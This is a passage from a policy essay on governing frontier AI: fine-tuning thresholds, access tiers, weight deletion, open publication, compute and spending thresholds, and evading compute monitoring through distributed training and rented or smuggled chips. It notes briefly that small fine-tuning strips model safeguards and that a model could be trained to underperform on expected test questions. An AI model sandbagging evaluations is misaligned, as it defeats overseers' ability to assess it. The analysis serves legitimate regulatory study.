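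American states ask for less detail. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must describe in its published framework how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't prescribe a register, encryption or background checks. Legislators did consider storage, since a 2025 bill's definition of catastrophic risk included harm from a developer's "storage" of a model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York and Illinois also rely mainly on plans that developers write themselves.

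### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Fine-tuning can change a model slightly or turn it into something the original developer never tested. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider, with legal duties of its own, only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

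By the usual formula, a third of the compute means a third of the tokens if the number of parameters stays the same. Someone who modified V4-Pro would have to train it on about 11 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for people who modify large models.

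If the company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that exceeds the threshold usually has to document only its own changes. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission, assess the risks and protect the new weights, because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks.

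Most fine-tuning is far smaller. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens:

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (10 \times 10^{6}) = 4.2 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

A third of 10²⁵ FLOP is roughly 800,000 times as much, and even a third of 10²³ FLOP is about 8,000 times as much. The person would need nearly 8 trillion tokens to reach the higher figure.

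The European Commission expects those who modify a model to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*, and it acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently meet the criterion. This is sensible for a firm that adapts a model to answer questions about its products, because requiring that firm to file documents with EU regulators would not make anyone safer.

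A small amount of training can also weaken a model's safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, review several experiments that found this and conclude that a safety test of the original model reveals little about the versions other people make from it. The dangerous knowledge is often already in the model, so removing its refusals takes much less work than teaching it something new.

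A compute threshold can therefore catch a company that adds substantial new abilities through long further training, but not someone who removes safeguards. Lowering the threshold to 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would cover the example above, but it would also cover a huge number of harmless projects, and the regulator still couldn't tell from the FLOP count whether the 10 million tokens were legal contracts or examples meant to remove refusals. A criminal who changes a model for his own use also wouldn't normally become a provider at any threshold, because he doesn't put the model on the market.

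A better rule would depend on what the change does. The Commission already mentions systemic risk in its underlying test and calls the one-third figure "indicative", so in principle a smaller change could count. But its FAQ presents one third as the threshold. A legislature could make anyone who distributes a version with weakened safeguards responsible for it, however little compute they used. That would work against companies and websites, but much less well against anonymous individuals.

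When customers fine-tune a model through the developer's own interface, the developer keeps the weights and can itself screen the training data, test the resulting model and refuse to run it. Toh and Jain point out that some customers also try to remove safeguards this way, but that the developer can detect these attempts and cut those customers off.

### SB 1047 and responsibility for derivatives

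California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. According to the law firm Pillsbury, fine-tuning one of these models with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the same compute figure.

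California's figure was fixed at 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That would have been 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, close to the EU's one third, but only 10% for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶.

An unmodified copy, or one that someone fine-tuned with less compute, remained a "covered model derivative". According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the July 2024 version barred anyone from making a covered model or a derivative available for commercial or public use if this posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The summary in the California Legislature's *SB 1047* also applies the developer's restrictions to both the original model and its derivatives. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that an early version went further and counted hazardous capabilities even if they appeared only after fine-tuning.

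The original developer would thus have had to consider what other people could turn its model into. There is a good argument for this, because the developer can test how easily its safeguards come off before release, while the person who removes them may remain unidentified. Under the EU's code, developers are similarly expected to test their safeguards against fine-tuning attacks.

The argument against this rule is that developers of open-weight models can't supervise the people who download them. If a small amount of training defeats a model's safeguards, the developer's only reliable way to comply is to withhold the weights of any model with dangerous abilities. Some people may want that result, but a legislature that wants it should say so in the law.

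### Deciding who gets access

When a model stays on its host's servers, the host can choose who uses it and change that choice later. The EU's code mentions a possible safeguard in which a developer starts with vetted users, watches how they behave and then admits more people.

The simplest method is an identity check, in which the host finds out who is opening an account. This makes it harder for a banned customer to return and gives the police a name if the account is misused. It doesn't show what the customer plans to do. A reseller can also pass the check and then sell access to others, and someone using a stolen login avoids the check altogether.

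In a trusted-user programme, the host also asks why an organisation needs the model and whether it can protect its access. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was one example. But logins can still be stolen from a vetted organisation. If 50 partners each give access to 100 people, and each login has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, the host should expect about five thefts a year. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos through one contractor's login.

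Toh and Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation want regulators to sort AI systems into three tiers and set conditions of access for each.

| Tier | Purpose | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI for Learning | Education and training | Open to anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2: AI for Exploration | Research, development, business use | Registered users, with stricter checks for more capable systems | Open or restricted |
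| 3: Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with complete records of use | Not available for public download |

A regulator would rate each system separately on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$$

For example, a company might describe its system as a teaching aid, which suggests Tier 1. Tests might show Tier 2 capability, and the system's ability to act for long periods with little supervision might suggest Tier 3. The system would then go into Tier 3, so the company couldn't escape the controls by declaring a harmless purpose.

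But taking the highest rating can restrict weak models unnecessarily. Toh and Jain would put a system for operational use in finance or aviation into Tier 3 even if it were quite weak. Its weights would then stay off the internet, even though a thief could do little with them that he couldn't do with a freely available model. A bank's use of such a model may well need regulation, but banking rules can provide that without restricting who downloads the model.

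Tiers have an advantage over an ordinary identity check because they leave most people alone. A student with a small model needs no account, while a company that wants an autonomous hacking agent has to explain why. Tiers also differ from a trusted-user programme in who sets the boundaries. Toh and Jain would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set them, with an international organisation setting common standards. If those bodies really were independent, neither a developer nor a president could easily give favoured companies early access, a reasonable worry about the lists of approved partners in 2026.

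The proposal is still a sketch. It doesn't give the test scores that separate Tier 2 from Tier 3, and its graphs are illustrations without measured data. Toh and Jain acknowledge that the science of testing models is young, that restricting frontier models concentrates ability in fewer hands, and that some developers abroad will publish their weights anyway. They hope to reduce the last problem by making frontier models harder to spread. To limit the concentration, they would keep Tier 2 broad and let vetted researchers and auditors into Tier 3.

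### Why nobody can verify deletion

A government might order a developer to delete a model after withdrawing its licence or banning that kind of system. Even if the developer deleted every copy, it might be unable to prove that it had done so.

An inspector can watch workers cut up a missile and then count the missiles that remain. Counting can't reveal that someone has copied a model file, because the original is still there. The EU's register would list where the known copies are, but the main concern is a copy that somebody left out of it.

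Training also leaves many copies to erase. Suppose a developer has 1,000 copies and a 99.9% chance of erasing each one. If each erasure is independent of the others, the probability of erasing them all is only about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Barnett thinks tamper-proof records kept throughout training might not show whether a model's weights have been copied, because someone could extract them by measuring physical signals from the hardware without this appearing in the records. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider because it owns the machines. If officials start monitoring the developer only after they learn about the model, a copy may already be elsewhere.

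If all stored copies of a model are encrypted, the developer can make them useless by destroying the keys, and an inspector could watch this happen. But it would be impossible to show that nobody had copied a key or saved the unencrypted weights while the model was running.

Barnett therefore thinks a government that wants to contain a catastrophically dangerous model should at least monitor what its developer runs afterwards, and keep watching for attempts to move the weights. A deletion order can still be worthwhile even if nobody can prove that every copy was deleted. Honest employees will delete the copies they control, and a criminal penalty gives the others a reason not to keep one. But the order shouldn't take effect too soon after an accident, because investigators may need the model to find out what went wrong.

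### Publishing the weights

Once a developer publishes a model for download, it can no longer enforce rules on who can access the downloaded copies or how people store, change or delete them, because it doesn't control those copies.

Neither the AI Act nor the code contains an outright ban on publishing models. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers who sign the code must also judge the risk acceptable before they release a model in any form.

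The Commission's guidelines allow a developer to check people's identities before they download a model and still call its licence open source, as long as the checks don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. But an open-source licence must let each recipient pass the model on, so the first person to download it can put it on another site within minutes, where nobody has to identify themselves.

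The first argument for restricting the publication of model weights is that it can't be undone. MIRI (2024), the institute where Barnett and Rahman work, told the US government that developers should publish weights only when confident that doing so won't cause significant harm. Testing before release can't fully provide that confidence, because people may later find new ways to make the same model more capable.

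MIRI also accepted the strongest safety argument for openness, that it lets many more outside researchers study how a model works and how to make it safer. It thought this favoured keeping the models of early 2024 relatively open while governments invested in other ways for researchers to study more capable ones. It mentioned research on models that run only on particular chips, or that resist fine-tuning for particular tasks. If models could reliably resist such fine-tuning, developers could publish some that would otherwise be too risky, but this wouldn't make a model safe if it already had the dangerous ability.

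Open weights have other benefits that access through a host can't easily provide. Toh and Jain mention running models privately on one's own machines, adapting them to languages that large companies neglect, and depending less on a few providers, which helped Hugging Face when it investigated the attack on its systems. Open weights also make a monopoly on advanced AI less likely.

According to Toh and Jain, the US agency that had received MIRI's comments concluded in July 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions and recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor the risks. Models have become much better at hacking since then, which is a reason to reconsider that conclusion. But the known attacks don't show whether open or hosted models cause more harm, because misuse on private machines is much harder to detect.

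The risk added by publishing a model depends mainly on what people can already download. A model that is weaker in every dangerous respect than an existing open-weight model adds very little. The first open-weight model that can find and exploit serious software flaws by itself could add a great deal, even if a hosted model has had the same ability for a year.

This favours restricting publication case by case, according to a model's dangerous abilities, and for a limited time. A developer could host the model first, while software companies use it to fix flaws, and publish it later. Suppose a six-month delay costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points, but not if a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model the next week. MIRI's rough estimate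 in 2024 was that open models lagged the frontier by about two years. By 2026 the lag had shrunk to months, according to Mint's account of the best Chinese models.

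## Which developers and training runs the rules should cover

A law on advanced AI can define which developers it covers by the compute used to train a model, the abilities the model shows in tests, or the size or spending of the company that trains it. Any of the three would probably cover a company that spends $12 billion on AI and uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run. The choice matters more for a start-up with an unusually efficient method, a large company that makes small but very capable models, or someone who steals a model instead of training one.

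### Training compute

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. Its great advantage is that a developer can estimate it before the training run begins. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating models by their abilities would be more direct. But those abilities may be discovered only after someone has stolen a copy of the model.

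President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the order was meant to capture future models, and no developer had officially reported one that large by July 2024. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set the threshold at 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the general one. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP also dates from 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, one of the best models of the day, that same year. Belfield puts its training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one.

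Neither number marks a point where models are known to become dangerous. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls 10²⁶ arbitrary. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that no research has found models above that threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe. They add that most supporters of California's SB 1047 defended it as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4. They accept rough proxies, which the law uses all the time, but argue that this one tracks danger badly.

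Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. That count predates the second half of 2026, so it is probably well out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's regulatory threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to it.

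Epoch AI projected that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. There doesn't seem to be a public count of the developers behind the models above either threshold. There must be fewer developers than models, since one company often trains several. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

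Even the count of models is partly guesswork. When a developer doesn't publish the details of a run, Epoch may estimate the compute from the model's benchmark results. This is circular, because compute is supposed to be a proxy for the capabilities that benchmarks measure. Epoch also had to check video generators such as Google's Veo 2, because a FLOP count doesn't distinguish them from models that can write hacking tools.

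A developer whose model is near a compute threshold has some choice over which compute to count, and that can determine whether the model crosses it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train by the usual formula, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry observers who put post-training at 10–20% of a model's total compute. At 10%, V4-Pro's total would be about 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The total also depends on whether the compute for DeepSeek's separate expert models counts.

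Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about the compute a developer spends on generating synthetic training data or on repeating part of a run after a breakdown. Each question has a reasonable answer, but two states may choose different ones and then disagree about whether the same model is covered. (Splitting a run across several sites doesn't reduce the total, though it may make the run harder to notice.)

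### How a fixed threshold ages

Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, the time until it has fallen 100-fold, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, is

$$t = \frac{\log 100}{\log r}$$

Published estimates of *r* include 3, 6 and 60, and they measure different things.

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well models predict text. It found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which is a little under 3-fold a year. This estimate leaves out improvements in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

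The 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who scored 179 models on a common scale built from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score *C* depends on its training compute *F* like this:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here *k* is the gain from extra compute, and *b* rises as methods improve. Comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the leading models, excluding distilled ones, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But *k* varied a lot between the families. Llama 2 alone implies a 4-fold fall each year, Llama 3.1 alone implies a 20-fold fall, and the full range is 1 to 50.

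The 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at how quickly other developers catch up. For each level on a benchmark index, the author found the least compute anyone had used to reach it and tracked how that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average across levels was a 57-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold. Individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which casts doubt on the method. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

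| Fall per year | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ at the ends of the published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 2.8 to 7.8 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.2 years to never |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 10 months to 6.6 years |

At $2 per chip-hour, reducing the run from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would cut its cost from $139 million to about $1.4 million.

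The relevant rate for misuse is the speed of catching up, because the worry is that somebody with little money will soon match an ability that only a rich company has now. By that measure, the 3-fold figure looks too low. A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* disputed its method but agreed that catching up is faster than 3-fold. He expected the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year, and the author also thought that quite likely. The critic also warned that such figures overstate real progress, since newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks.

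In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, lead author on the 3-fold and 6-fold studies, gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He cautioned that this guess could easily change. At 10-fold a year, the compute needed to train a model with a given ability would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

Past rates of algorithmic progress may also be a poor guide to future ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 in small training runs (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Earlier work had estimated that training efficiency improved 22,000-fold over that period, but the researchers could account for less than 100-fold at small scale. Much of the rest seems to come from a few changes that help more as runs get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design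 behind today's language models. If they are right, progress comes in jumps, and developers with small budgets benefit less than the averages suggest.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. In early 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed 10²⁶ FLOP above the frontier, but according to Epoch, a few models passed it that year. Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was possible by 2030, which would be 2,000 times the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

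Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are far behind the best and misses more that would have alarmed people when legislators chose the number. Raising it, as Belfield says governments intend to do, fixes the first problem but makes the second worse. Lowering it to keep up with better methods would soon make it absurdly low. If methods become 6 times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 4.6 × 10²³ after three years, and a run of that size costs about $640,000.

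### Distillation and longer reasoning

Distillation can lower the compute needed much faster than general progress does. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a copy of the early language model BERT that kept 97% of the original's ability and took 3% of the compute to train. If the same ratio held for a model at the American threshold, which is far from certain, the copy would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below both thresholds. But somebody has to train the original first, so officials would at least know that the ability existed.

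Letting a model reason for longer when it answers also breaks the link between training compute and capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both fields within months.

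The effect also appears within a single model. A reader of the MIRI post pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 50 on the benchmark index when it reasons at length and 41 when it doesn't. A threshold for training compute can't account for that difference, or for the difference between one copy of a small model and hundreds working together.

Barnett sees one limit to this. If a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of computation per task, only people with large data centres can use it dangerously, and governments may already be monitoring those centres. This would help against a small group with a few rented chips, but not against a company or a state.

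### Measured ability

A rule based on what a model can do addresses the danger directly, and better training methods don't make it obsolete. Trump's executive order of June 2026 takes this approach, using classified tests of hacking ability.

However, testing comes late. Developers can test checkpoints during a training run, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's abilities are hardest to judge then. If a security rule applies only once a checkpoint fails a test, that checkpoint will have been unprotected until then.

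Officials would also need a scale. The one that Ho and colleagues built in 2025 predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* the difficulty of the benchmark, α how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so a law could in principle cover every model above, say, 2.5.

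But an overall score doesn't show the differences in ability that matter most for misuse. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A model built to design viruses could have a modest overall score and still be the most dangerous model. A legislature would therefore have to set a separate limit for each kind of danger.

Rules based on a model's abilities are also easy to game if developers do the testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brings it under the law. It could also test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly on the questions it expects. Outside testers with full access can prevent much of this, but only for models they know about. They may also mistakenly bring some weak, harmless models under the rules if developers trained them on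 questions very like those in the test.

### The size of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than trying to define which models are dangerous. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Officials could use accounts and budgets to determine who is covered before any particular training run begins.

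They argue that many of the risks don't come from any single model. A company may fail to guard a secret training method, allowing a foreign government to steal it and build a powerful model. It may hire a saboteur or quietly abolish an internal safety check. Two of its models may be dangerous only in combination, for example a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them. A law that regulates companies can deal with all of these risks without requiring anyone to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

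They compare AI developers with drug makers and banks. Regulators approve a drug as a product because its contents stay the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a bank as an institution because bad management can make a sound financial product risky overnight. AI developers keep retraining their models and changing the safeguards, so in this respect they resemble banks more than drug makers.

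A developer might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and that such a trick would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

A fixed spending threshold also becomes outdated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or $1 billion about every nine days. These figures don't match the sample law's definition of research spending, but they show how quickly a $1 billion threshold can go from covering few developers to covering many. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the threshold to need adjusting, though less often than one based on compute. Legislators without technical training can also follow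 company spending more easily than training methods.

The trigger is designed to exempt small companies. A newcomer could rent the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and still be far below the $1 billion threshold. Exempting such a company is good for competition but risky if it keeps its model weights on a poorly secured server.

The more serious objection is that a small group can be dangerous without spending much. A group that steals a model may spend nothing on research, and one that waits for training to get cheaper may need only the $1.4 million run. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread this widely, and say they have no very good answer. Strict rules on possessing and using powerful models might be needed, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan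 put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of the most advanced models.

A law for large developers could make theft less likely by requiring them to guard their models' weights, but it wouldn't apply to the thief afterwards. A law based on a compute threshold could, at least on paper. A stolen copy of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is still above any threshold the original met, so the law can make it illegal to hold or host the copy, however little money the holder has.

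### Choosing a measure for each aim

The three measures come apart in cases like these:

| Case | Compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | Dangerous ability in tests | Spending above $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run | Covered before training | Covered after tests | Covered before training |
| Large company's small reasoning model | Missed | Covered after tests | Covered before training |
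| Newcomer's 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run | Covered before training | Covered after tests | Missed |
| Very large but harmless model from a small company | Covered needlessly | Left alone | Left alone |
| Small group's 10²⁴ FLOP model with an ability that once took 10²⁶ | Missed | Covered only if someone tests it | Missed |
| Thief with a copy of the large company's model | Model covered, if anyone finds the copy | Model covered, if anyone finds the copy | Missed |

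If the aim is to find the largest developers early, spending is the best measure, because it covers everything they do and officials know it before training starts. Covering developers that pass either a spending or a compute threshold would also bring in newcomers. By contrast, California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to developers that pass both its compute and its revenue thresholds, so a rich company that made only small reasoning models would escape them. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention triggers of both kinds without choosing between them.

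A law meant to catch every dangerous model has to depend on what models can do. Compute should serve as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, as Heim and Koessler suggest. Officials should also test some models below the compute threshold, especially small ones from leading developers and new open-weight models, which they can examine on the day they are released. Neither this testing nor any threshold will catch a model that a small group trains or steals and keeps to itself, because nobody who knows about it has any reason to report it.

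## How strict the rules must be to close the gaps

A government that only wants to slow most offenders can use much milder rules than one that wants to stop everyone. Many criminals use whichever model is easiest to get, so customer checks and well-guarded weights would delay some of them. To stop every company and private group, a government also needs to control chips, because a determined group can buy or rent its own. Even chip controls won't stop a foreign state, which can hide a data centre on a military base and order its engineers to keep quiet.

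The aim also determines how often the rules may fail. Suppose 50 groups try to train a forbidden model and the rules have a 95% chance of stopping each one. On average, two or three groups would succeed, which is a good result if each success only leads to some more fraud. If a single success could lead to an engineered epidemic, the government may want a 95% chance that nobody succeeds. The rules would then need a 99.9% chance of stopping each group (0.95^(1/50)).

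### Training split across many sites

Officials can find a large data centre by its size and power use, so a developer who wants to hide a training run might split it among many small sites. Rahman describes DiLoCo, a family of methods for splitting training this way. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then exchange their changes to the weights, average them and start the next round from the result.

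Home internet is fast enough for this if the sites compress what they send. For a model with 160 billion parameters, a site must send 160 billion changes. At two bytes each, that is 320 gigabytes, which would take about seven hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Compressing the changes 150-fold would cut that to less than three minutes. The model Covenant-72B was trained over the internet with almost that much compression and little loss of quality.

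Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments monitor every site with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Rahman, their colleague at MIRI, estimated the cost of training large models across sites just below that limit, assuming 100-megabit connections and up to 740 days per run.

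| Training compute reached | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute that would give an equally good model in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (as for Llama 3) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

For the smallest run, 32 H100s at $25,000 each cost $800,000, and servers and networking roughly double that.

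Split runs waste a lot of computation. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and a small site can hold only a small model, which the evader then has to train on more data than is efficient. Rahman multiplies the operations performed by one factor for each loss:

$$C_{\text{quality}} = C_{\text{performed}} \times \eta \times \chi$$

Here η is the share that remains after losses from splitting, and χ is the share that remains after losses from the model's size. For the 34 sites, this gives 2.77 × 10²⁵ × 0.37 × 0.625, or about 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

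This makes the threat to existing laws smaller than it looks. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer could train an equally good model in an ordinary data centre, for less than a third of the money, without having to notify anyone. A developer would also have no reason to spend $3.8 billion on hidden sites to escape California's duties, because California doesn't regulate an openly trained model of the same quality. Rahman thinks his measure is a little too pessimistic, because developers like small models with extra training, which are cheaper to run. Splitting a run makes sense mainly where a government forbids large runs or rarely permits them. If a government banned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could spend $31 million to train a model about six times over the limit.

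A strict ban would also make slow, hidden runs more attractive. It is pointless to train for longer than

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. Beyond that time, a developer who starts later with better tools will finish with a better model. At the growth rates of 2026, *T* is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict agreement would slow growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which raises *T* to the 740 days in his estimates. That also gives inspectors two years to find the sites.

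These cost estimates are much more reliable for a few sites than for thousands. Rahman took his main efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and applied them to up to 250 times as many. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the ban's limit.

He also rated six possible remedies, and recommends the last four.

| Remedy | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
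|---|---|---|---|
| Slower internet connections | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

The mildest useful rule is to make owners register their clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order required this of clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. The threshold would have to be more than 6,000 times lower, or about sixteen H100s, to cover the sites in Rahman's estimates. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so even this threshold would affect few individuals, but it would affect many universities and small companies.

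Rahman wants the limit to cover memory as well as speed. Fifty older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280, so they can hold a much larger model. With a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost the evader about 50% more. The text of the agreement now includes such a limit, but it would not affect the $1.6 million run, because that run already uses 16 H100s at each of its two sites.

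Whistleblowers are also less likely to expose a run that uses few sites. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalty, and Rahman would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal training. Suppose each site needs three workers and each worker has a 1% chance per year of reporting the run. The chance that somebody reports it within two years is about 87% with 34 sites, but only about 11% with two. Scher and colleagues mention halving the limit to eight H100s, but this would mainly force the smallest evader to use four sites instead of two. To stop an evader that small, a government has to know where nearly all the chips are.

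### Smuggled chips

A registry would require companies to report every sale, transfer and disposal of an AI chip. New chips are fairly easy to track. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Chips already sold are harder to track. Barnett worries particularly about smuggled chips, which may have no sales or shipping records.

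Small errors in a chip registry matter because an evader needs few chips. If a country has a million AI chips and its registry omits one in a thousand, the 1,000 missing chips are enough for 31 of Rahman's two-site runs.

New chips could also report their location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would reveal a chip in the wrong country much more easily than one in the wrong building. A large group of chips that suddenly stopped replying would also alert officials. Most existing chips can't report their location this way, and Rahman notes that evaders can mix old, untracked chips with new ones in the same run.

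The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports. The measure is cheap and also works for old chips, but an American reward is of little use to an engineer whose own government runs the smuggling.

Barnett would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent from large data centres instead. That would keep the chips easy to find, but small laboratories would depend on a few cloud companies and could no longer keep sensitive work entirely on their own machines.

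### Rented chips

A registry of chip owners misses people who rent chips. The mildest remedy is to have cloud providers check their customers' identities, as banks do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes such checks in its plan for a "pause button" that governments could use to stop large training runs. The paper compares the checks to income tax that an employer withholds before payday, and later inspections to a tax audit.

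If cloud providers each checked only their own customers, they would miss a careful evader. The evader could split the $1.4 million rent for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP among 20 providers, and each would see an unremarkable bill of $70,000. Some bank customers use the same trick, dividing large deposits into small ones, so banks report suspicious patterns to a central authority. Cloud providers would have to do the same, and they would also have to find out who really owns each customer, since an evader can set up 20 companies.

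The burden falls mostly on honest customers. If providers mistakenly flag 1% of 100,000 customers, officials have to investigate 1,000 innocent companies, and each company has to explain confidential work to a government. Providers could reduce the number of mistaken flags by looking at what the chips do. Scher and colleagues point out that training normally needs much faster connections between chips than inference, so a provider could offer slow connections to anyone and fast ones only to customers it has vetted. But methods like DiLoCo are designed to train over slow connections, so restricting fast ones will become less reliable as these methods improve.

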